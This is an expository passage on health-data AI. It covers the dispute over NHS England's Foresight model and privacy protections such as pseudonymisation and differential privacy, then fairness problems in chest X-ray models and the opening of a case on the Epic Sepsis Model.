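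In 2020 the health secretary directed NHS Digital, whose functions passed to NHS England in 2023, to collect the GP records for COVID-19 purposes. The researchers therefore did not need each patient's consent, but they could use the records only for work related to COVID-19. A consortium studying COVID-19 and heart disease had access under a data sharing agreement, and Foresight became one of its projects.

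Under UK law, each GP practice is the data controller for its patients' records, so it decides how to share them and is responsible for that decision. After the project was announced in May 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it had not known that anyone was using the pandemic data to train an AI model. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health News, 4 June 2025) reported that NHS England had paused the project for a review by its data protection officer.

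NHS England replied that a group representing the GP profession had reviewed the data sharing agreement. The campaign group medConfidential, which opposes the use of records without patients' knowledge, says this is not enough. Its complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), quotes minutes showing that the GP group discussed the wider agreement in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023, and medConfidential found no record that the GP group or NHS England's advisory group had considered it. Both accounts can be true, because approval of a broad programme does not show that anyone examined a project added to it later.

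The complaint also reports that NHS England ended the consortium's separate approval route in June 2025 and sent its pending projects to the independent advisory group, which at first did not support most of them.

### Foresight's status

The ICO's findings are known mainly from medConfidential, a critic of the project. Its 2026 article *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is mostly about another research programme, says the ICO identified NHS England as the data controller and accepted its view, which medConfidential disputes, that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (September 2025) recorded that the regulator had withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model from someone who had requested it.

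In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, which medConfidential quotes at length. Before the project was paused, they had trained several versions of Foresight, including one on the full dataset, and run initial tests on outcomes related to COVID-19. They had not yet asked NHS England to clear any results for release. medConfidential concludes that the 2025 publicity was not based on any checked results, and says the project remains paused.

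In February 2026 the health secretary issued new directions that open the pandemic GP data to other health research. According to NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service*, the directions cover people in approved studies who have consented, and some who lack the capacity to decide but whose consultee believes they would have wanted to take part. The directions would not cover a new version of Foresight for general use, because nobody asked the 57 million people for their consent.

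### What opting out does

An opt-out puts the burden on patients to learn about a use of their records and object to it. Patients in England have two main opt-outs. With a Type 1 opt-out, a patient tells their GP practice not to share their GP record for purposes other than care. The national data opt-out covers confidential information used for research and planning across the health service. It has exceptions and does not generally apply once an organisation has removed identifiers to the required standard.

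NHS England excluded people with a Type 1 opt-out from the pandemic GP collection. It did not apply the national opt-out, because the rules made an exception for the pandemic. ZME Science notes that people who had declined to share GP records could still appear in Foresight's data through hospital visits and vaccinations.

If someone opts out after a model has been trained, NHS England can remove their record from the dataset, but the record has already influenced the model. The only certain way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the record.

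### Removing names does not make records anonymous

Before the researchers could use the data, NHS England replaced each person's name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code. This process, called pseudonymisation, lets researchers link a patient's hospital and GP records without knowing who the patient is, but it leaves the medical history intact. ICO guidance treats pseudonymised data as personal data.

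In its complaint, medConfidential points out that a woman's record still contains the dates she gave birth, and that three such dates are almost certainly unique to her. Even two may be enough to identify her. About 1,500 women in England give birth on a typical day. If half of them have another child within the next four years, those 750 later births are spread over nearly 1,500 days, so on average fewer than one other woman will share both dates. A relative or former colleague who knows the children's birthdays could find the mother's code, and with it every diagnosis in her record.

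An organisation can make patients harder to identify by shifting dates, grouping ages or deleting rare conditions, but this also removes information a model might need. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, acknowledged in comments reported by ZME Science that the risk of someone being identified from rich health data cannot be ruled out completely.

### Secure research environments

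A secure research environment holds the records in one place, and researchers must work on them there. NHS England admits only approved researchers, and staff check results before release. The trained Foresight model also had to stay inside the environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but, according to NHS England, could not see the data or the model.

OpenSAFELY, another platform for GP records, publishes researchers' analysis methods so that others can inspect them. A 2025 patient leaflet, *NHS OpenSAFELY*, explains that researchers must pass a course before viewing results and that a GP practice with legitimate concerns can switch off access.

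These controls protect against theft and careless copying, but they do not determine whether a project has permission to use the data, which was the main dispute over Foresight. A large model is also difficult to check before release. Staff can look at a table and remove any count small enough to identify someone, but nobody can read billions of model parameters to see whether they contain a patient's history. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) therefore argues that medical findings should leave the environment but models should not. That would protect patients, but a hospital could use the model only by connecting its own systems to the environment.

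### How much models memorise

A model memorises when it stores details of particular patients as well as general patterns. An attacker might then get it to complete a patient's history or reveal whether that patient was in the training data.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, inserted made-up names into hospital notes, trained language models on them, and then tried to recover the conditions linked to each name. Simple methods recovered little, though the team warned that stronger attacks might succeed. BERT is an older kind of model that fills in missing words and is not designed to write long passages.

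Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025) studied a generative model closer to Foresight in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. They gave the model varying amounts of a patient's record and checked whether it produced sensitive details from the rest. The model leaked more when the attacker already knew more about the patient. An attacker who must already know a dozen dated test results to learn one more fact is a smaller threat than one who needs only an age and a postcode. The team also tried to separate memorisation from ordinary prediction, since a model can guess that someone on insulin has diabetes without having seen that person's record. Patients with unusual conditions face more risk because fewer people share their histories.

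Results for one model do not automatically apply to another with different data, size or training. Outsiders cannot run these tests on Foresight because only approved researchers can access it.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the records in one place. Jha, Durak and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical framework for responsible foundational models in medical imaging*, describe the usual process:

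1. A central server sends the current model to each hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients.
3. The hospitals send back the changed parameters but keep the records.
4. The server combines the parameters, usually by averaging them, and sends out the new model.
5. The hospitals repeat the process until the model stops improving.

The average normally gives larger hospitals more weight. Suppose one parameter is 0.30 after training at a hospital with 8,000 patients and 0.50 at a hospital with 2,000. The server sets it to 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.34. Jha and colleagues expect the method to make models fairer because the models learn from more varied patients. But the average stays close to the larger hospital's value, which may not work well for the smaller hospital's patients.

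Researchers have begun to apply federated learning to models like Foresight, as in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026). It removes the need for one large store of records, but the parameters can still leak information about them. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker could sometimes reconstruct training images from the updates that participants share. Federated learning also requires a legal basis for using the records. GPs who objected to training AI on pandemic data could object just as reasonably if it took place on their own computers.

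### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular patient and the other does not. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

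P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must hold in both directions. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection because it makes the results with and without the patient harder to tell apart. The term δ (delta) allows for a small chance that this limit fails.

With ε = 1 and δ small enough to ignore, a patient's participation can make any result at most e (about 2.72) times as likely. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 1, studying the model can justify raising those odds to at most 2.72 to 1, or a chance of about 73%.

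| ε | Maximum change in odds | Belief that starts at 50% | Belief that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | At most 52.5% | At most 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | At most 73% | At most 2.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | At most 99.97% | At most 97% |

In differential privacy, δ should be well below one divided by the number of patients. A procedure that published each person's full record with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.00001, but with 57 million patients it would expose about 570 of them.

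The privacy guarantee also depends on whether it applies to each hospital visit or to a patient's whole record. If a developer protects each visit with ε = 1, a patient with ten visits has only the weaker guarantee of ε = 10. Differential privacy does not hide general facts. If a model learns that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about a smoker whether or not that smoker's record was in the data.

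### Training with differential privacy

Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016) set out the standard method in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of patients and calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the parameters to reduce errors. The private version changes each step:

1. Pick a random batch of patients.
2. Calculate a separate gradient, g, for each patient.
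3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by the smaller of 1 and C/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is its length.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, and add random noise in proportion to C.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the model.
6. Add this step's privacy cost to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen budget.

Clipping limits how much one patient's data can change the model, and the noise hides the remaining influence. In the simplest calculation, the privacy losses from each step are added together, so 100 steps at ε = 0.01 give a total of ε = 1. Abadi and colleagues found a tighter bound on the total loss, which allows more training within the same limit.

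Small groups tend to lose more. If the clipping limit C is 1, a patient with a common illness might have a gradient of length 0.8, which clipping leaves unchanged, while a patient with a rare illness that the model predicts badly might have a gradient of length 5, which clipping cuts to a fifth. Noise adds to the problem because the same amount covers large and small groups. In a batch of 1,000 patients, a subgroup of 10 can contribute a combined gradient of length 10 at most, compared with 990 for everyone else.

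### The cost in accuracy

In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2021), Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues trained private models to read chest X-rays and to predict deaths in hospital. Accuracy fell steeply as they strengthened the privacy guarantee, and large demographic groups disproportionately influenced the predictions.

Later results on images were better. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) used 193,311 chest X-rays. With ε just under 8, the average area under the curve fell from about 0.90 to 0.87. Private training mostly did not widen gaps by age or sex, though there were signs that performance fell more for difficult diagnoses and some subgroups. The large dataset probably helped, because noise matters less when a model learns from more patients. Neither study shows how much the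 method would reduce the performance of a model like Foresight, which predicts tens of thousands of event types, many of them rare.

An ε of 8 is a weak formal guarantee, as the table shows. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) nevertheless defend even larger values in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*. In their experiments, very large values of ε prevented attackers from reconstructing images and barely reduced accuracy, so they consider it negligent to use no differential privacy at all. This is a good argument for a minimum level of protection. It is less reassuring for patients who want to hide that they were in a dataset, such as one from an HIV clinic, because an attacker can learn that without reconstructing anything.

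### Collecting less data or enough to test fairness

Privacy rules require developers to collect as little data as possible, but fairness tests need details such as ethnicity, and enough patients from each subgroup. Suppose a team expects a model to have a sensitivity of 80% in one ethnic group and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It needs about 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 people in that group who have the condition. If 1% of people have the condition and the group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample would need about 1.2 million people.

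In its case study, NHS England defends Foresight's scale by arguing that smaller datasets often overlook minority groups and rare diseases, and that a model meant for everyone needs data that represent everyone. Critics at medConfidential reply that researchers should respect people's refusals and keep to the purpose for which the NHS collected the data. They also question the Foresight preprint's statements about representing the whole population. The NHS had built a better ethnicity dataset during the pandemic, but the group did not find it among the datasets listed in the preprint.

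Ignoring refusals can also make data less representative in the long run. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reports that a health minister told MPs that mistrust of Palantir, a US company that supplies NHS data software, was driving people to opt out. Opt-outs had risen by roughly 60,000 in four months, or about 0.1% of 57 million people. This increase would barely affect a national model if it were spread evenly, but if many of these people belonged to one small community, the model could become less accurate for that community, and the team would have fewer records with which to detect the problem.

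FUTURE-AI leaves each project to decide how to balance privacy and fairness, and this is easier in testing than in training. In the example above, a team could invite about 25,000 members of the ethnic group to take part instead of taking 1.2 million records at random. An independent tester could hold their data in a secure environment and give the developer only the results for each subgroup. EU law similarly allows some use of sensitive data to correct bias, under strict conditions. The drawbacks of inviting members of one group are that those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and that a minority would have to hand over more information than everyone else to find out whether the model works for them.

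## Chest X-ray models that miss disease more often in some groups

Once a developer has a label and enough records, it trains and tests a model. A fairness test at this stage compares the model's errors across subgroups. Researchers have run many such tests on chest X-ray models, using large image collections that hospitals have released for research.

These models look for conditions such as pneumonia, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. One proposed use is triage, in which software sorts new X-rays so that doctors see the most urgent cases first. If the software wrongly labels an X-ray as normal, the patient goes to the back of the queue.

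### Underdiagnosis in three collections of X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three US collections of chest X-rays, first on each one and then on all three combined.

| Collection | Source | Images | Patient details used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | A Boston hospital, 2011–2016 | 371,858 | Sex, age, race, insurance |
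| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 223,648 | Sex, age |
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | Sex, age |

The models received only the images. They gave each image a score for "no finding", which means no sign of disease, and the team applied the same threshold to all patients. The underdiagnosis rate was the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labelled "no finding". It equals 100% minus the sensitivity for disease of any kind.

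In the Boston collection, the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. They often missed it even more in patients who belonged to two of these groups. They missed it more often in Hispanic women than in White women, and most often in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or insured by Medicaid. The Stanford models also missed disease more often in women and younger patients. The NIH models missed it more often in men and in people over 80, but the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying, and its sample of people over 80 was very small.

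The team found that the groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. They concluded that the models were biased towards labelling these patients healthy. A model that was simply less accurate for women, for example, would miss more disease in women and also raise more false alarms.

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review by Alluhaibi (2026), reports published sensitivity gaps of 6 to 28 percentage points across sex, age and race in the Boston and Stanford collections. Researchers built these models to study them, so the figures do not show how many patients were harmed.

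### Models that recognise race from an image

The models had no information about race except what the images contained. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that models can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists had generally believed contained no information about race. For Black patients' chest X-rays, the area under the curve was 0.94 to 0.99, where 0.5 would be guessing, and it was 0.96 to 0.98 on another hospital's images. Models also recognised race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96 across the original collection and other hospitals' scans) and mammograms (0.81).

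The team looked for an explanation of how the models recognised race but did not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance (0.55), and recorded diagnoses did little better (0.61 at most). Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. The models could usually recognise race from one ninth of an X-ray. They still recognised it after the team had filtered images so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

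Models may be worse at recognizing race in other kinds of medical images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos but were much worse at predicting race, which they apparently inferred from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

A developer therefore cannot make an X-ray model ignore race by withholding the race column, just as leaving race out did not correct the care-management score. A model that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease, but the concern is that it may do so as a shortcut. A model could take a similar shortcut with age. If most young patients in the training data were healthy, it might lean towards "no finding" whenever the lungs look young. Gichoya and colleagues did not measure whether models took such shortcuts.

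### Four measures of fairness

Researchers compare subgroups in several ways. The table applies four common measures to a model that flags disease.

| Measure | What must be the same in every subgroup |
|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity | The share of people with the disease whom the model flags |
| Equal false positive rate | The share of people without the disease whom the model flags |
| Equal predictive value | The share of flagged people who have the disease |
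| Subgroup calibration | The observed rate of disease among people with the same predicted risk |

Sensitivity is also called the true positive rate, or TPR. The false positive rate, or FPR, is 100% minus the specificity. A model satisfies "equalised odds", a standard that many fairness studies use, if its TPR is the same across groups and so is its FPR.

The choice of measure can change which group appears worse off. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the models missed disease more often in younger patients, but that a "no finding" result was more likely to be correct for them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients are ill and the model misses 30 of them (30%), while 500 of 1,000 older patients are ill and it misses 100 (20%). If the model correctly clears 810 healthy young patients and 400 healthy older ones, 30 of the 840 "no finding" results for young patients are wrong (4%), compared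 with 100 of 500 for older patients (20%).

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A short calculation shows that sensitivity, false positive rate and positive predictive value (PPV) depend on one another. Let N be the number of people in a group and p the share who have the disease (the prevalence).

1. The model correctly flags N × p × TPR people.
2. It wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR people.
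3. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones.
4. Therefore N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) gives:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Suppose a model has a TPR of 0.8 and a PPV of 0.6 in both group A and group B. Disease prevalence is 30% in group A and 10% in group B.

- Group A: FPR = (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.8 = 0.229, or 22.9%
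- Group B: FPR = (0.1/0.9) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.8 = 0.059, or 5.9%

To see why, suppose group A has 1,000 members and group B has 3,000, so that 300 people in each group have the disease.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 300 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 160 | 160 |
| People without the disease | 700 | 2,700 |
| False positive rate | 22.9% | 5.9% |

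The model makes the same number of correct flags in both groups and 160 false alarms in each, but those false alarms are among 700 healthy people in A and 2,700 in B. A healthy member of A is therefore almost four times as likely to get one. If the developer instead set the FPR at 10% in both groups and kept the TPR at 0.8, the PPV would be 77% in A and 47% in B. The TPR, FPR and PPV can all be equal across the groups only if the groups have the same prevalence, the model makes no false alarms, or it never finds the disease.

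Calibration conflicts with equal errors in a similar way. Let a be the average predicted risk among people with the disease and b the average among people without it. In a calibrated model, the average prediction equals the prevalence p, so p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, which gives b = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − a). If a is 0.6 in both groups, b must be 0.17 in A and 0.04 in B. People without the disease will therefore get higher scores on average in A than in B, even though the model is calibrated for both groups.

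A team therefore has to choose a measure that suits the system's purpose. For triage, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider missed disease the main harm. If a flag led directly to an invasive test, false alarms would matter more.

### Biased models or faulty diagnoses

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the 2021 study could not separate bias in the model from bias in the data. They describe three ways in which subgroups may differ: the mix of patients, the prevalence of disease, and how accurately the data record it. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also challenged the study in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

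Prevalence did differ in the Stanford collection, where 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40, depending on race. A model that learned this difference would tend to give younger women higher "no finding" scores. If the same threshold were used for everyone, the model would miss more disease among younger women and raise fewer false alarms, the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpreted as selective underdiagnosis.

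Later results partly support this explanation. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) found that an ordinary model missed disease more often in Black patients than in White patients at a fixed threshold, but that the two groups did not differ significantly in area under the curve or calibration error. Much of the racial gap may therefore come from where the threshold is set. For older patients, however, the area under the curve was much lower, and moving the threshold cannot change that.

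The original team holds that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even where prevalence differs between groups, because a missed diagnosis harms the patient whatever its cause. This is a good reason to care about the gap, but the remedy still depends on the cause. If prevalence differs, a developer can resample the data or adjust thresholds. If the recorded diagnoses are wrong, someone has to relabel the images.

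Many of the labels in the Boston and Stanford collections are wrong. Software produced them by searching radiologists' written reports. Zhang and colleagues cite checks of the software's "no finding" labels, which had an F1 score of 54.3% on the Boston collection and 76.9% on the Stanford one. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and is 100% for perfect labels.

Diagnostic errors that affect one group more can hide a biased model or make a good one look biased. Suppose 100 women have a disease and their doctors missed it in 20. A model that copies the doctors will have a sensitivity of 100% when measured against their records, but its true sensitivity is 80%. A model that finds all 100 cases will appear to raise 20 false alarms. Missed diagnoses like these cannot by themselves explain why the 2021 models appeared to miss more disease in women, and could mean that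 the true gap was larger.

Random label errors also distort comparisons between groups, as Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) explain in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. If a model is right about 90% of patients in every age group but 10% of older patients' labels are randomly wrong, its measured accuracy for them will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, compared with 88% for younger patients if only 2% of their labels are wrong. Petersen and colleagues report that Zhang's team found the most label errors among the oldest patients, so part of the measured age gap may not be real.

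### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is better sampling. In the Stanford collection, a model had an area under the curve of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women, a gap that *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* links to the larger number of men in the data. A developer can collect more images from women or use the existing ones more often in training. Collecting images takes time and money and places more demands on patients, while repeating old ones adds no new information.

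More images may also not be enough. Petersen and colleagues describe an experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues in which models trained only on women still performed worse for women than for men on some diseases, including collapsed lung. Breast tissue can obscure part of the chest in a frontal X-ray, so disease may be harder to detect in women. In that case, the developer needs better information, perhaps from another type of scan.

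Synthetic images are a cheaper supplement. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models (2025)*, a model trained on 565,000 synthetic X-rays and then on 66,000 real ones had a 19% to 23% smaller underdiagnosis gap between its best-served and worst-served subgroups in three collections. In PadChest, a Spanish collection, the gap fell from 60 percentage points to 49, which is still very large.

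Reweighting makes errors on some patients count for more during training. If a group supplies 1,000 of 10,000 images, giving each of its images a weight of nine gives the group as much influence as all the other groups combined. Some methods keep raising the weight of whichever group the model serves worst. Raising a small group's weight also makes its labelling mistakes count for more. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods meant to help the worst-served group and found that none did better than simply balancing the data.

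Adversarial training tries to remove information about the patient's group. A second model tries to guess the group from the first model's internal representation of the image, and the developer trains the first to diagnose disease while making the group hard to guess. In simplified form, the first model minimises:

diagnostic error − λ × the second model's error in guessing the group

Setting λ (lambda) to zero gives ordinary training. As Zhang and colleagues raised λ, the gaps in sensitivity and specificity eventually closed, but the area under the curve fell for all groups and calibration worsened. The method can also discard useful information, since age and sex affect the risk of many diseases.

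Using a separate threshold for each group leaves the trained model unchanged but flags patients in different groups at different scores. This can easily equalise sensitivity, but it may create a large gap in false alarms. The hospital also has to know each patient's group, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that racial categories have unclear boundaries. The number of thresholds also grows quickly when characteristics are combined. The Boston collection has two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three types of insurance, giving 2 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 180 combinations, many with too few patients to set a reliable threshold.

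Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, avoided this problem by setting one threshold for each rare disease instead of each group. They chose thresholds that found as many cases as possible in the worst-served group, as long as at least 5% of flags were correct in validation. In VinDr, a Vietnamese collection, the share of rare findings that the model missed fell from 47% to 27%, but the number of flags someone would have to check for these findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-ray studies. Requiring at least 10% of flags to be correct reduced this to 18.2 flags per 100 studies, with 31% of rare findings missed. These percentages are imprecise because the test images contained only 56 rare findings. In the larger Boston collection, the model still missed 74% of rare findings with the 5% rule.

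### Whether to lower performance for the better-served group

Suppose a model finds 90% of cases in one group and 80% in another. A developer can equalize these rates by making the model worse for the first group until it also finds only 80%, which philosophers call levelling down. If the first group has 100 people with the disease, ten more of them go undiagnosed, and nobody in the second group benefits.

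Some fairness methods level down in practice, which means they close the gap between groups by making results worse for the better-off group. The methods that Zhang and colleagues tested for equalising errors did not improve results for any group. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that this happens because fairness is measured only as a gap, which closes equally well when one group gains or the other loses. They conclude that developers can rarely justify levelling down, because in medicine it harms people for no purpose, undermines solidarity between groups and wastes a chance to help those who are worse off. A strict egalitarian could still defend it on the grounds that the inequality is unjust in itself.

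Their alternative is to require a minimum rate for every group. With a minimum sensitivity of 85%, the developer in the example would raise the second group's sensitivity from 80% to 85% and leave the first group's at 90%. Five more people would get a diagnosis, but the second group would probably also have more false alarms, and a gap of five points would remain. Zhang and colleagues similarly favour judging a model by its performance for the group it serves worst. Neither approach determines how high the minimum should be.

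Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down, in which the better-served group loses and nobody gains. But if radiologists have time to check only 200 flagged X-rays a day, flagging more patients from the worse-served group means flagging fewer from the better-served one. A hospital could reasonably accept that loss because it helps the worse-served group.

### Fairness that did not transfer to other hospitals

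A developer may correct a model on one hospital's data and sell it to many others. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the correction still works on data from elsewhere. The researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston collection, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together), using six training methods with various settings. They then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

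Within the Boston collection, reweighting and adversarial training worked better than Zhang and colleagues had found. For an enlarged heart, ordinary models' miss rates differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some corrected models nearly closed this gap with a similar area under the curve. The two studies may be compatible, because a developer who trains many models can pick a fairer one with little loss of performance, while forcing exact equality causes a larger loss. However, for "no finding", models with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

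The models with the best overall accuracy in Boston were usually also the most accurate at other hospitals. Fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the models that were fairest by age in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere (correlation 0.98). For collapsed lung, models that were fairer by sex and race in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere (correlation −0.50). The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, and positive but weak in 3 more.

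In the team's example, a model underdiagnosed women and men at almost the same rate at Stanford. When it moved to Boston, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The developer could not have found this gap with Stanford data alone.

Developers often have no data from the hospitals that will use their product, so the team also tested ways to choose a model in advance. Choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original data was not the best method. Models that contained the least information about patients' demographic groups had smaller gaps on average at new sites, and adversarial training produced the fairest models there. These methods make a fair model more likely, but a deployer still has to repeat the subgroup tests on its own patients.

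### Foundation models

Recent work has moved to foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of general data and then adapt to many tasks. CheXzero, for example, learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports rather than with diagnosis labels, so in theory it might have avoided some of the errors in such labels.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) still found large gaps between groups when they tested CheXzero in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. On 666 Stanford X-rays, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, but its miss rates differed more between subgroups than theirs did. Radiologists had labelled these images directly, so mistakes by report-reading software cannot explain the result. The sample was small, however, and included only about 36 images of Black patients if their share was the same as in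 the full collection. In the much larger Spanish collection, the gap in miss rates between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 percentage points for 45 of 48 findings.

The 2025 team also gave three experienced radiologists 480 X-rays and asked them to guess each patient's race. The radiologists did only slightly better than chance, while a simple classifier using CheXzero's internal representation identified Black patients with an area under the curve of 0.78.

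It is less clear that this information causes the gaps. In the 2024 study, models that contained more information about age had larger gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups (correlation 0.82). *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) found no such pattern. The researchers added different components to the foundation model Rad-DINO, without changing the model itself, and tested each version on Boston X-rays. The version with the most elaborate component raised the area under the curve for pneumonia from 0.79 to 0.86 and contained the most information about race, but its gaps between subgroups shrank for some diseases and grew for others. A version that used only Rad-DINO's early layers contained the least information about race and had some of the largest gaps.

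The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. The 2024 team compared error rates at a threshold, while Gupta and colleagues adjusted the test set so that subgroups had the same prevalence, then compared areas under the curve. Measuring how well a model recognises race is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its errors in each group.

A small gap between groups is not enough to recommend a model, because the model may still perform poorly overall. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model (2025)* compares several foundation models by sex and age and finds some bias in most of them. DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, had no significant gaps but also the lowest median score.

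### Documenting the data

Many of these disputes depend on facts about the data that a tester cannot see in the images. The STANDING Together initiative publishes guidance on documenting health datasets openly, so that users can judge whom the data represent and what their limits are.

| What to document | Example | Why it matters for fairness tests |
|---|---|---|
| How patients entered the data | The NIH hospital admits only people whose illnesses it studies | Gaps may differ at an ordinary hospital |
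| Whose details are missing | The Boston collection lacks race and insurance for about 100,000 X-rays of patients who never entered intensive care | Results by race describe mostly sicker patients |
| How much is missing | Only 49% of the VinDr test images record the patient's sex usefully, and 69% lack age | Subgroups may be too small to compare |
| Who or what assigned the labels | Software read the reports in Boston and Stanford | Its errors may be more common in some groups |

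A dataset should also state whether it counts untested patients as free of the disease, a practice that *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research (2026)* warns about.

Documentation has received less attention than methods for correcting models. Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 documents on fair health AI in *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, and found that 23 discussed fairness measures and 8 discussed whether data were representative. Alluhaibi scored 87 publications on their reporting of ten items needed to interpret a fairness study, such as subgroup sizes and thresholds, and the average score was 4.6. Only five of the original studies defined their measures clearly enough for Alluhaibi to consider combining them, and those five defined a gap too differently to produce an overall estimate. Alluhaibi also could not rank the remedies, because researchers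 had tested them on different data with different measures.

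## A sepsis alert that performed worse in hospitals than its developer reported

An AI system may be less accurate in hospitals than its developer reports. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, was already in use in hundreds of US hospitals when outside researchers published a large test of it. They found that it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms.

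### Sepsis and how the model works

Sepsis is an overwhelming reaction to infection. The reaction damages tissue and can cause organ failure. At least 1.7 million adults in the United States develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* (2026). Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but early sepsis is hard to recognise because fever and a fast heart rate are also common in other illnesses.

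Epic Systems sells the health-record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Its first sepsis model combined information from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 to 20 minutes. When the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen, the software could alert a nurse or doctor. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. The company had built and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (2021).

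### How the model reached hundreds of hospitals

Hospitals that used Epic's record software could switch on the model at no extra charge. In July 2021 the news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The payments came from an "honor roll" programme that also rewarded other technical upgrades. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and required a sepsis prediction model, but not necessarily Epic's own.

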